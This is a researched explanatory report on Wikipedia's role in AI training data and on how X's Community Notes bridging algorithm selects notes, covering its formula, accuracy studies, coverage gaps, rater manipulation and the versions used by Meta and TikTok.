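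Developers already give Wikipedia considerable weight. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the training mix. Training went through Wikipedia's text about 3.4 times on average, but covered less than half of the largest collection of web pages. Developers have since disclosed less about their training data, so the present share is hard to know. The SimpleQA test and the memory section of Google's FACTS test also rely heavily on Wikipedia, so a model that learned a mistake from Wikipedia could receive credit for repeating it.

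### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each has its own editors and administrators. Administrators are volunteers who can delete pages, lock articles and block other users. English Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators, who watch one another. A small edition may have only a few dozen, so a determined group can gain control of it much more easily.

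A 2021 evaluation published by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, found that a group of administrators and editors had effectively controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. The group promoted nationalist views and distorted articles about the Second World War, in some cases playing down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia at the time. It sometimes blocked editors who objected, and it used extra accounts to create the appearance of support.

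Croatian newspapers reported on the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students to use other editions. But the foundation generally leaves decisions about content to volunteers. While that independence protects Wikipedia from interference by its owner, it gave little help to the Croatian volunteers who wanted change and lacked the votes to remove the administrators.

In 2020 and 2021, editors from across Wikimedia's projects banned one of the leading administrators from every project. The Croatian community then removed others from their positions and began rewriting the distorted articles.

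Croatian Wikipedia had formal rules on neutrality and sources throughout, so a developer who checked only the rules would have found nothing wrong. Comparing language editions would have been a better test, because the English and Croatian articles on the same wartime camp described it very differently. The developer would still have had to decide which edition to believe. Also, a model trained on a 2019 copy would not have changed when editors corrected the articles.

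## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes uses a formula to select notes approved by people who usually disagree. Researchers call this kind of formula a *bridging algorithm*. Because the formula makes the selection, contributors never need to talk to one another, whereas Wikipedia editors who disagree have to argue until they agree on a text. Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch, before the company became X.

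### The life of a note

If the California governor's office posts its claim of "ZERO job loss" on X, readers can request a note, and a contributor can also write one unprompted. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) reports that new contributors need six months of activity on the site, a phone number that X has verified and a history of following its rules. They start by rating notes and earn the right to write them. AI writers, which X has allowed since July 2025, join by a separate route, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Eight of them wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Only people can rate notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, defend this rule in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with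 LLMs* as the basis of public trust in the system.

A contributor writes that estimates of the job losses range from none to about 18,000, and links to a study on each side. At first only other contributors can see the note, which has the status "Needs More Ratings". They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as incorrect information or argumentative language.

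Contributors choose what to rate, unlike the paid raters in the Allen study, who each received 20 articles. In the early data, most ratings came from people who had found a note while using Twitter normally, so followers of a post's author were more likely to rate notes on it. X also has a feed of notes that need ratings. X fills it mainly with notes on recent posts that it expects to get many likes and reposts, and gives preference to notes that the first raters liked. This saves raters' time, but if the first few raters are hostile to a note, it may not get many more ratings.

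X reruns its scoring program as ratings come in. A note needs at least five ratings before the program can label it "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and only Helpful notes appear under the post for everyone to see. X's documentation, as updated in March 2025, says that a note with a high enough score must still wait at least 30 minutes so that more ratings can arrive. A second program then predicts whether the note would soon lose its Helpful status, using signs such as a sudden burst of ratings, and can hold it back for up to 180 minutes. As a result, fewer notes appear and then lose their status, but many good notes appear later. X allows this program to delay up to 60% of the notes that eventually settle as Helpful.

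A note can later lose its Helpful status if new ratings lower its score. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes one that reached Helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. This can happen because the mix of people who have rated the note changes, even if the facts behind it stay the same.

### The formula

The scoring program turns the three ratings into numbers, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then tries to predict every rating from a few simple quantities. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula as

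r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

- r_un is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*.
- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the generosity of this particular rater. It is positive for someone who likes most notes and negative for a harsh rater.
- i_n is the helpfulness of the note, after allowing for everything else in the formula. It is the note's score.
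- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint, both as positions on the same line. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, the product lowers it.

The program works out contributors' viewpoints from which notes they liked, without being told how they vote. Two people who consistently rate the same notes differently therefore end up far apart. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the plus and minus signs have no political meaning, because reversing all of them would leave every prediction unchanged.

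A single line represents people's opinions only crudely. Goyal and colleagues defend using one for the United States, where one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in votes in Congress. It may work less well elsewhere. The Oversight Board warned that where religion, language, ethnicity and caste also divide people, a note could win agreement from both sides of one division while most people on each side shared a prejudice against a minority.

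To find all these values, the program adjusts them step by step to make the predictions closer to the actual ratings. It minimises the sum, over all ratings, of the squared prediction errors, plus a penalty for large values:

0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²).

Statisticians use such penalties, called *regularisation*, to keep a model from overfitting sparse data. Here the penalty also makes the model favour notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful, because it is five times as heavy on a note's helpfulness as on its viewpoint.

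Suppose all of a note's raters are at f_u = +0.8, and they rated it 0.4 higher than μ and their generosity would predict. The program could fit the extra 0.4 with i_n = 0.4, at a penalty of 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024, or with f_n = 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, at a penalty of 0.03 × 0.5² = 0.0075. If the raters' own values stay fixed, the exact fit with the lowest penalty uses both, with i_n at about 0.10 and f_n at about 0.38. The program therefore attributes most of the praise to the raters' shared opinion, and the note's score stays low.

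Now suppose half the raters are at −0.8 and like the note just as much. Any change in f_n that raises the predictions for one half lowers them for the other, so the program has to fit nearly all of the extra approval by raising i_n. A note can therefore get a high score only if people with different viewpoints like it.

The same penalty pulls a new rater's estimated viewpoint towards zero, so the program treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes to show a leaning. This keeps the estimates stable, but Goyal and colleagues note that a partisan with a new account can pass for the kind of neutral rater whose approval counts most.

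In the original design, Wojcik and colleagues ran the calculation twice. After the first run, they gave every note a provisional status, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, a threshold that also appears in X's *Contributor scores*. They also dropped people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before the second run. They keep out careless and malicious people, but they have the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method, because someone who is right when most others are wrong looks unreliable.

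### A worked example

Wojcik and colleagues labelled a note Helpful if its i_n was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or less. The basic rule for showing a note now also limits f_n. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule as i_n above 0.4 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

This example has two notes and two groups of raters, one group at f_u = +0.8 and the other at −0.8. μ is 0.10, and every rater has average generosity, so i_u is 0.

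| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating at f_u = +0.8 | 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.68 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.64 = 0.89 |
| Predicted rating at f_u = −0.8 | 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.52 | 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.64 = −0.39 |
| Average if nine raters in ten are at +0.8 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

Nobody can give a rating of −0.39, so that figure means the predicted rating is a firm "not helpful". Note A gets lukewarm approval from both groups, while one group loves Note B and the other rejects it. If X averaged the ratings and nine in ten raters came from the group that loves Note B, Note B would score higher.

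Note B fails both conditions, but a note can also fail only the second. A note with i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.6 has predicted ratings of 1.03 and 0.07. Its score is high enough, but one group would still find it almost worthless, so X doesn't show it.

None of these numbers depends on whether a note is true. Note B could be accurate, and Note A could repeat a mistake that both groups make. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the misinformation researcher DiResta looked at a false claim about the election results that spread on X in June 2026. Contributors had written 60 notes on 29 posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Of the 60, 51 debunked the claim, citing sources that included the county's official results page, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status, so none was shown on the posts. Notes can also fail because too few people rate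 them, so the count alone doesn't show that all 51 were like Note B.

The effect depends on the kind of dispute. On the governor's post, a note that describes studies on both sides has a fair chance of approval from both groups, while one that flatly announces heavy job losses would probably divide them. The first note is also the better answer, since economists haven't settled the question. When experts have settled a fact but one group rejects it, a note that states the fact plainly is likely to divide raters. Usually no note appears in that case, rather than a wrong one. An AI developer who took the absence of a note as a sign that the post was accurate would then get the fact wrong.

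X has since added rules to the basic one, including one that comes closer to measuring accuracy. The program predicts how likely each rater is to tag a note as "Incorrect" (X, 2025). If the tag is surprisingly popular among raters who seemed unlikely to use it, the note needs a higher score to appear. This resembles the method of Prelec and colleagues, except that the predictions come from past ratings instead of the raters themselves. The rule can only make a note harder to show, so it cannot help an accurate note that one group dislikes.

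X also runs several versions of the model at once, including some for particular topics. X may hold back a note on one of these topics until the topic model has enough ratings, even if the note qualifies under the main model. In an experiment, X has shown a random group of users extra notes chosen by a new "Gaussian Model", which it hopes will let many more helpful notes appear. Researchers therefore have to record which version was running, because the same ratings could produce a different status a few months later.

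### Majorities, public code and the owner

Birdwatch first used a simpler rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A group could satisfy that rule by rating its favourite notes in large numbers. Under the bridging rule, extra votes from people who always agree with one another mostly raise f_n, as in the calculation above. A group has to persuade its opponents, or pose as them, to get a note shown. The system could therefore resist an honest majority and still be vulnerable to people who pose as opponents.

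X publishes the code and daily updates of the notes, ratings and contributor data. Anyone with enough computing power can download the files, run the program and compare the results with what X shows. Goyal and colleagues used this data to study 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 presidential election. No AI company or fact-checking organisation lets outsiders rerun its verdicts. But a rerun produces only a score, without the explanation that Salaverría values in a fact-check.

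The system also gives X's staff no built-in way to approve or reject a note because of what it says about a dispute. According to X's documentation, the formula always determines a note's final status. This makes it somewhat harder for the owner to control which notes appear, for example by removing them from a friend's posts.

X controls the formula. *Community Notes*, the introduction to its public code, explains that staff develop the program in a separate internal system and export the code when they deploy an update. They consider outside proposals for alternative scoring methods but have not opened the core algorithm to ordinary contributions. X could raise the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 at any time, and thousands of notes might disappear before outsiders had read the new code. This would be an imprecise way to protect a single post, since it would affect notes on every side. A rule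 for one topic could be more selective, and outsiders would have to detect it from its effects in the data.

### What the Birdwatch paper found

Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm at Twitter and tested whether the notes it chose changed what people believed. They built it with data from the first 45 weeks of the pilot, in which 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes. The typical note had four ratings, so they kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten.

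The researchers then surveyed Twitter users who were not contributors. One group saw only a potentially misleading post, and another saw the post with a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the note and judged how helpful it was.

The December 2021 survey of 7,387 participants compared ways of choosing among 38 notes. People who saw notes picked by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes picked by the old 84% rule. Bridging also improved the notes' reputation by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

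A second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 participants and 46 notes, found a smaller reduction of 26%. Some decline was to be expected because the researchers had used the first survey to choose the algorithm, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties. The chosen notes were rated helpful by 64% of participants, including nearly 80% of Democrats and almost half of Republicans.

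Twitter also ran a live experiment that showed notes to a random subset of users. Those who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the annotated posts. The researchers think the true effect was larger, because delays in their data put some people in the wrong group.

These are good results for a few hundred characters of text, but they measure persuasion. Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if it made people less likely to agree with a potentially misleading post. A convincing false note on a true post could pass the same test. The researchers acknowledged that notes were not guaranteed to meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

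The notes changed whether people agreed with a post's claim, but made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether the post itself was accurate. The researchers suspect that some readers accepted the correction but felt that the post still expressed a larger truth. Agreement with the claim is the better measure for an arbiter of facts, though the gap suggests that a correction may change people's outlook less than the main figures imply.

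Wojcik and colleagues raised the problem of Note B themselves, saying that a system that needs agreement across camps might, in an extreme case, work only on trivial subjects. They reported that Birdwatch was producing high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics, and said they would keep watching for the problem as the system grew.

### What Meta and TikTok copied

According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), the company started with X's public code and planned to change it over time. By that November, Meta (2025) was describing a "Helpful Consensus" score with two parts. *Helpfulness* counts the "helpful" ratings, and *consensus* measures whether they come from people who have disagreed about other notes.

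In Meta's example, three contributors rate notes on football videos. Alex and Harshita like five notes that Maria dislikes, and none of the five appears. When all three like a sixth note, it has a better chance of appearing. Meta doesn't say how high a note must score to appear. It argues that the real algorithm is too complex to give an exact number of ratings or amount of disagreement. X publishes its thresholds, although its algorithm is also complex.

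| | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Helpful, somewhat helpful, not helpful | Helpful, not helpful |
| Ratings needed before a contributor's ratings count | 10 | 10 |
| Basic rule | i_n above 0.4 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 | Score above an undisclosed threshold |
| Current scoring code | Public | Not public |
| Data on notes and ratings | Published daily | Promised, but not available to the Oversight Board in March 2026 |

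Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, describes the other rules. Meta admits contributors at random from a waiting list, which makes it harder for a group to join together. Each note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Contributors can't change their ratings, and a note's status becomes permanent two weeks after publication. If contributors leave the programme, their published notes disappear, even accurate ones.

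Meta had no appeal process in November 2025, but a user whose post has a note can now ask for another review, in which different contributors rate the note. The note stays visible during the review and comes down if the new raters agree that it is unhelpful. This is closer to a second opinion than to the hearing that Evans and colleagues had in mind, since the user cannot present evidence to the new raters. Meta's staff can remove a note that breaks the company's general content rules, but Meta promises not to decide which notes people write or how they rate them.

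Meta's notes cover politicians, unlike its fact-checking programme, so contributors could annotate the governor's claim. A note doesn't reduce a post's distribution or count as a strike against its author, although Meta currently shows no advertisements next to posts with notes. These lighter consequences may make disputes over notes less bitter than those over fact-checkers' ratings.

TikTok calls its version Footnotes. Truong and colleagues report that it uses the same core algorithm as X, and that neither TikTok nor Meta gives researchers access to its data or its version of the code. TikTok said that about 80,000 people had qualified as contributors when the programme began in July 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, pointed out in comments published by the Oversight Board (2025) that nobody outside TikTok and Meta can check how many people take part in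 their programmes.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release the same categories of data as X, including the text of notes, the ratings and the history of each note's status. Without the ratings, outsiders can read the notes Meta publishes but can't study the ones that failed, which would include any accurate notes that one camp blocked. An AI developer using notes as labels could apply its own stricter threshold to X's ratings, but would have to accept Meta's threshold without knowing what it is.

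## How accurate, complete and secure Community Notes has been

Meta and TikTok release too little data for outsiders to test their notes thoroughly, so most of the evidence comes from X. The notes that researchers have checked are mostly accurate, but most misleading posts never get a note.

### How accurate the notes are

In 2024 the medical journal JAMA published the best-known test of the notes' accuracy. John Ayers of the University of California San Diego and colleagues randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. Their reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged what each note was about, how credible its sources were and whether it was accurate. They rated 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate,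 credible, researchers say*. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs and tabloids. The reviewers agreed on the accuracy of 96% of the notes before they discussed the rest.

These are excellent results for anonymous volunteers, but the subject was narrow. Vaccine notes made up only 1.4% of the 45,783 notes in the data. Most answered claims about side effects or conspiracy theories, on which doctors can consult a large body of research. No reviewer could have judged a note on the minimum wage with the same confidence. The sample is also small enough that one error in 205 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. Finally, a sample of notes provides no information about false posts that had no note.

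*Fact-check?* (2026) covers a wider range of subjects but relies on a weaker judge, Grok, the chatbot built into X. It uses Grok's verdicts on 19,042 posts that people had asked it to check. X showed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. More than a third of the notes on posts judged accurate added context or corrected a side detail without disputing the main claim, so about 1% of those posts had a note that contradicted Grok. If posts judged accurate and inaccurate were equally common, roughly one displayed note in nine would contradict Grok. Some of those notes were probably right, since Grok makes mistakes too, but the figure is a reason not to apply the 97% from the vaccine study to every subject.

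Some notes are not fact checks. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the US midterms, which he considered a first chance to see what Meta's contributors would do in a national election. He used an AI model to sort the notes by subject, and about a quarter concerned US politics. Some debunked claims by politicians, but many gave unnecessary context or the writer's opinion. A developer who labelled every post with a note as false would mislabel some accurate posts, even if every note were correct.

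### Most misleading posts have no note

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), a research organisation, analysed all 1.76 million notes in X's public data from January 2021 to March 2025. Chopra (2025) reported that more than 90% of them were never published, and that the share published had declined over time. The share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

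*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 11.97%, because it counts only notes that called a post misleading. In the other 27% of notes, contributors argue that a post needs no note, and X never displays these. Since 11.97% of the remaining 73% is about 8.7% of all notes, the two results agree. Raters reached a verdict of Not Helpful on 2.81% of the notes that called a post misleading, and the other 85% never got a verdict.

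X can be right to leave a note unpublished, because some notes aren't good enough to publish and several people may write notes on the same post when X needs to show only one. DDIA also found that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, of which X published 3.1%. It is easier to judge coverage by counting how many of the posts that probably need a correction have one.

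Mantzarlis did this with the posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked. Besides the 3.0% figure for Instagram mentioned earlier, he found that 20.5% of posts on X had a note. Meta replied by citing its total number of notes, and said that its programme is much newer than X's and needs time to establish itself. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that such a programme can appear to correct falsehoods while the most important claims, especially polarising ones, go without a note.

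NewsGuard ran a similar test on false claims about the 2026 midterms. It reported that X had failed to flag 93.1% of them and that 13 posts had notes, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the percentage as a share of posts, which would make the sample about 188 posts. NewsGuard has a commercial stake in a bad result, as it does in its audits of chatbots.

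| Posts examined | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|
| X posts that AFP's US bureau had checked (Mantzarlis) | 20.5% |
| X posts on which at least five users had requested a note (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | 17.1% |
| X posts that Grok judged inaccurate (*Fact-check?*) | 7.0% |
| X posts with false midterm claims (NewsGuard) | 6.9% |
| Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had checked (Mantzarlis) | 3.0% |

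None of these is a random sample of false posts, and users sometimes request notes on accurate posts. But even in the most favourable row, four in five posts have no note.

Notes also tend to arrive late. In early 2025, half of the notes that X published appeared within 4 hours and 47 minutes of submission, or 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. DDIA reports a much longer average of 14 days for the same year. A few very late notes could explain at least part of the difference, because they raise the average without affecting the median. For example, if nine notes in ten took five hours and the tenth took 138 days, the average would be 14 days.

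Even a note that appears within a few hours is late for a viral post. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that past studies found notes become visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened. This delay may be why estimates of the notes' effect vary so much. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses by the same team. The first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and the second found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

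How much the delay matters to a developer depends on how a model uses the notes. Training text is often months old, so any note that was going to appear has usually appeared by then. But a chatbot that searches X an hour after a false story breaks will find the story without the correction.

More notes will not fix the shortage of verdicts unless more people rate them. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submissions grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). The total number of ratings therefore barely changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). AI writers add notes to the queue but cannot rate them.

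Human contributors were already leaving. Indicator reported that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Its researchers also compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.4 with those whose note scored just below it. The notes should have been about equally good, but people whose note was published were 5% more likely to write another. Although the effect is small, it suggests that volunteers have less reason to stay when X publishes fewer notes.

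### Why divisive posts get fewer notes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined whether the bridging algorithm finds the political divisions that matter in each country, and what happens to notes on divisive subjects. They used about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from around the world. For 13 countries, they also estimated the political positions of X accounts from the members of parliament those accounts followed, so that they could compare them with the viewpoints the algorithm inferred from ratings alone.

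The algorithm's line matched political divisions well. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats fell on the other. For two posts whose notes fell on opposite sides, you could tell which was which from the posters' political positions about 81% of the time on average across the 13 countries, compared with 50% by guessing. In Japan and Brazil the line also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions. These results are reassuring for anyone who feared that a method built for American politics would fail abroad, but the 13 countries don't include India, where the Oversight Board's concern about overlapping social divisions is most pressing.

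Because the algorithm succeeds at finding the main political division, notes on the most divisive subjects are the least likely to appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this on notes about four elections, covering the period from one month before each vote to one week after.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
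| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X showed election notes about three-quarters as often as notes in general in the three European countries, but less than half as often in the United States. It showed 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, topics with few political defenders.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check whether the election notes were accurate. Some of the gap could exist because people write worse notes during a campaign, in which case the algorithm would be right to reject more of them. But their argument about design doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because it follows from the requirement for agreement, and X decides how strict that requirement is.

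The same data bear on whether X's owner, Elon Musk, protects his own posts. By March 2025, contributors had written more than 19,000 notes on over 3,300 of his posts, and about 3% of those posts ended up with a visible note. The share was even lower, under 0.1%, for annotated posts from Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which Musk opposed, so disagreement among raters explains the pattern better than favouritism does. Both figures may be too low, because people often delete a post after a note appears and the researchers could examine only the posts that remained.

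### The Los Angeles ballot claim

The false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026 is a good test of this weakness because the truth was easy to establish. During the count, posts on X said that Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a new batch. DiResta explains that the Associated Press's automated feed had added the votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, about a minute before it added those for Pratt's group. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across both, more than Bass's 12,850.

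The county's results were public, and the US Attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration official, reviewed them and called the claim false. Yet X showed none of the 51 notes that corrected it. According to NoteTracker, a research tool, nearly all of these notes had enough ratings, but the raters were deadlocked.

DiResta concludes that when one party's supporters are motivated to believe a claim, their disagreement can block a basic fact-check. She also considers a less gloomy explanation, that the raters may have been too similar because they came from the people who had seen the posts. She doubts this was the main problem, because the posts had millions of views and many people were openly disputing the claim.

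The system did avoid a wrong verdict, since none of the eight notes that contributors wrote defending the false claim appeared either. Silence does less damage than endorsing a falsehood, but a developer who needed a ruling on this claim would have found a better one on the county's website or from PolitiFact. The case shows that clear evidence isn't enough to prevent such failures. DiResta chose it because the system had failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

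### Simulating the algorithm's mistakes

Truong and colleagues created artificial notes and raters whose true qualities they had set themselves, because nobody knows the correct outcome for every real note. They ran X's public code on the resulting ratings and compared its decisions with those it would have made with perfect information. They report four error rates, of which two matter most. The *suppression rate* is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the *pollution rate* is the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

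An invented example shows how these differ from more flattering measures. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes are helpful.

| | Published | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful notes | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Unhelpful notes | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All notes | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The suppression rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%, and the pollution rate is 40 out of 160, or 25%. But only 5% of the unhelpful notes were published, and about 10% of the unpublished notes were helpful. Reporting only the last two numbers would make the algorithm look very reliable.

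When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm did well, with a suppression rate of 1.3% and a pollution rate of 7.0%. Because real contributors rate only a tiny fraction of notes, Truong and colleagues built larger simulations with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as they are on X. The average rater rated fewer than 1% of the notes, so the algorithm had much less evidence for telling whether a note was good or its raters were generous.

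The suppression rate then rose above 40% in most of their simulations, even though every rater was honest. Their discussion gives 30–40% for the mildest conditions, with no polarisation and no preference for rating one's own side. The suppression rate exceeded 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. The pollution rate reached almost 80% when the notes themselves were highly polarised.

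Truong and colleagues then added *bad raters*, who deliberately mark down notes they think are helpful. When about 12% of all raters consistently did this, the suppression and pollution rates both reached 100%, so the algorithm published no helpful notes. The filter that removes unreliable raters had worked until then, but at that share the bad raters changed the overall outcome enough to pass it. Bad raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's notes, and they barely affected the other side's. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a much smaller share of bad raters was enough, in some cases 5%.

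The filter's reliance on agreement also gives honest contributors who want to keep a good record a reason to predict what others will approve, which may differ from what is accurate. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this reliance *consensus-based auditing* and note that since September 2022 X has tied contributors' eligibility to agreement with the eventual outcome. Newcomers have to rate notes in line with their final status before they can write any.

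These simulations are best read as a stress test. In them, "helpful" means that a number in the model is high, not that the note is true, so a pollution rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of published notes are false. Many of the errors were also small. In the simulations without bad raters or bias, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. The simulated raters behave as the formula assumes, which real people may not. X has also added rules and models beyond the basic one that Truong and colleagues used to judge errors.

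The thresholds for bad raters are even harder to apply to X. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by March 2025, and 12% of them would be 138,000. A group that large would be difficult to organise and hide. But the simulated bad raters were scattered at random, whereas a real group could concentrate on the few posts it cared about, and half of all notes have 26 ratings or fewer. So the 12% threshold probably overstates the risk of the whole system collapsing, but a smaller share of raters could probably distort the notes on a particular post.

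Real data are consistent with this, at least for missing notes. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users were never shown the accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts that had one.

### An apparent campaign in the 2024 UK election

A much smaller group seems to have influenced notes during the British general election of 2024. Indicator found five accounts that acted together on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They repeatedly argued, sometimes in identical words, that these posts needed no correction, and rated down 97% of the corrective notes on them. Notes on the 84 posts lost their visible status more often than usual. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

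Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and neither the Conservatives nor X replied to its questions. The accounts' arguments were sometimes right, and some of the notes they opposed stayed up. The evidence that the five accounts coordinated is strong, but it is hard to tell how many notes disappeared because of them. Notes on a party leader's posts attract many hostile ratings during a campaign, and ordinary Conservative supporters may have caused some of the losses on their own.

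Outsiders found this group only because X publishes its ratings. The data are complete enough that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) could reproduce the status of 99.8% of notes. Outsiders might not notice a similar group on Facebook or TikTok.

For a developer, the main risk of such a campaign is that it removes notes about only one side. If a group suppresses corrections of one party's false claims, the notes left to train a model will contain more evidence that the other party lies, even though every note is accurate.

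### Do people trust notes more than fact-checkers?

Supporters of Community Notes often defend it on grounds of legitimacy, since many Americans distrust fact-checkers. The experimental evidence is favourable, though it does not test this argument directly. In 2024 Drolsbach and colleagues showed people misleading posts with either a community note or a short flag, such as "Checked by fact-checkers". According to Borenstein and colleagues' summary, people trusted the notes more than the flags regardless of their political beliefs, and the notes helped them identify misleading posts.

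The comparison gave the notes an advantage, because a note explains what is wrong and a flag does not. People may have preferred the notes only because of the explanation. A fairer test would show the same text twice, once attributed to users and once to fact-checkers. *The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also attributes the notes' apparent popularity partly to their explanations and to the openness of the system. It adds that the features that make the system credible also make it slow and weak on polarising subjects.

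*Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and rated each approach for trust, scalability and impact. It reached a different conclusion about trust, finding that professional fact-checkers were generally more trusted, though their scalability was low to moderate. Community systems could handle far more posts, and their trust and impact were moderate. One study that compared the two directly found no significant difference in how much they reduced misinformation.

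Their finding can be reconciled with the experiment, because trusting fact-checkers as a profession is different from trusting a flag that gives no explanation. Only five of the review's 21 studies compared the two systems, 11 were American or focused on the United States, and the ratings required considerable judgement because the studies measured such different things. Brandtzaeg and colleagues acknowledge that writing many notes helps little if few appear in time. Trust in both systems was fragile and fell when people suspected political bias.

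Whether people have good reason to accept the system's authority is a separate question. Anyone can inspect its data and rules, but its contributors are volunteers who were not chosen to represent the public, and X releases no information about who they are. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1% of the contributors allowed to write notes had written 31.2% of the notes. Researchers who recruit a politically balanced crowd, as Allen and colleagues did, know much more about whose judgement they are relying on.

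### How much notes depend on fact-checkers

Borenstein and colleagues examined 664,000 English notes to see how many cite professional fact-checks. At least 5% linked to a fact-checking organisation or to an article with a phrase such as "fact-check" in its web address. The share was 7% among notes that reached Helpful status and 1% among those that raters found Not Helpful. Notes on posts tied to conspiracy theories or broader false narratives were about twice as likely to cite a fact-check as to rely on other kinds of source alone.

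Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 3.5% of notes worldwide link to fact-checkers. An earlier study by Kangur and colleagues found 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news. At least a quarter of all notes cite established news outlets, and 8.9% cite Wikipedia.

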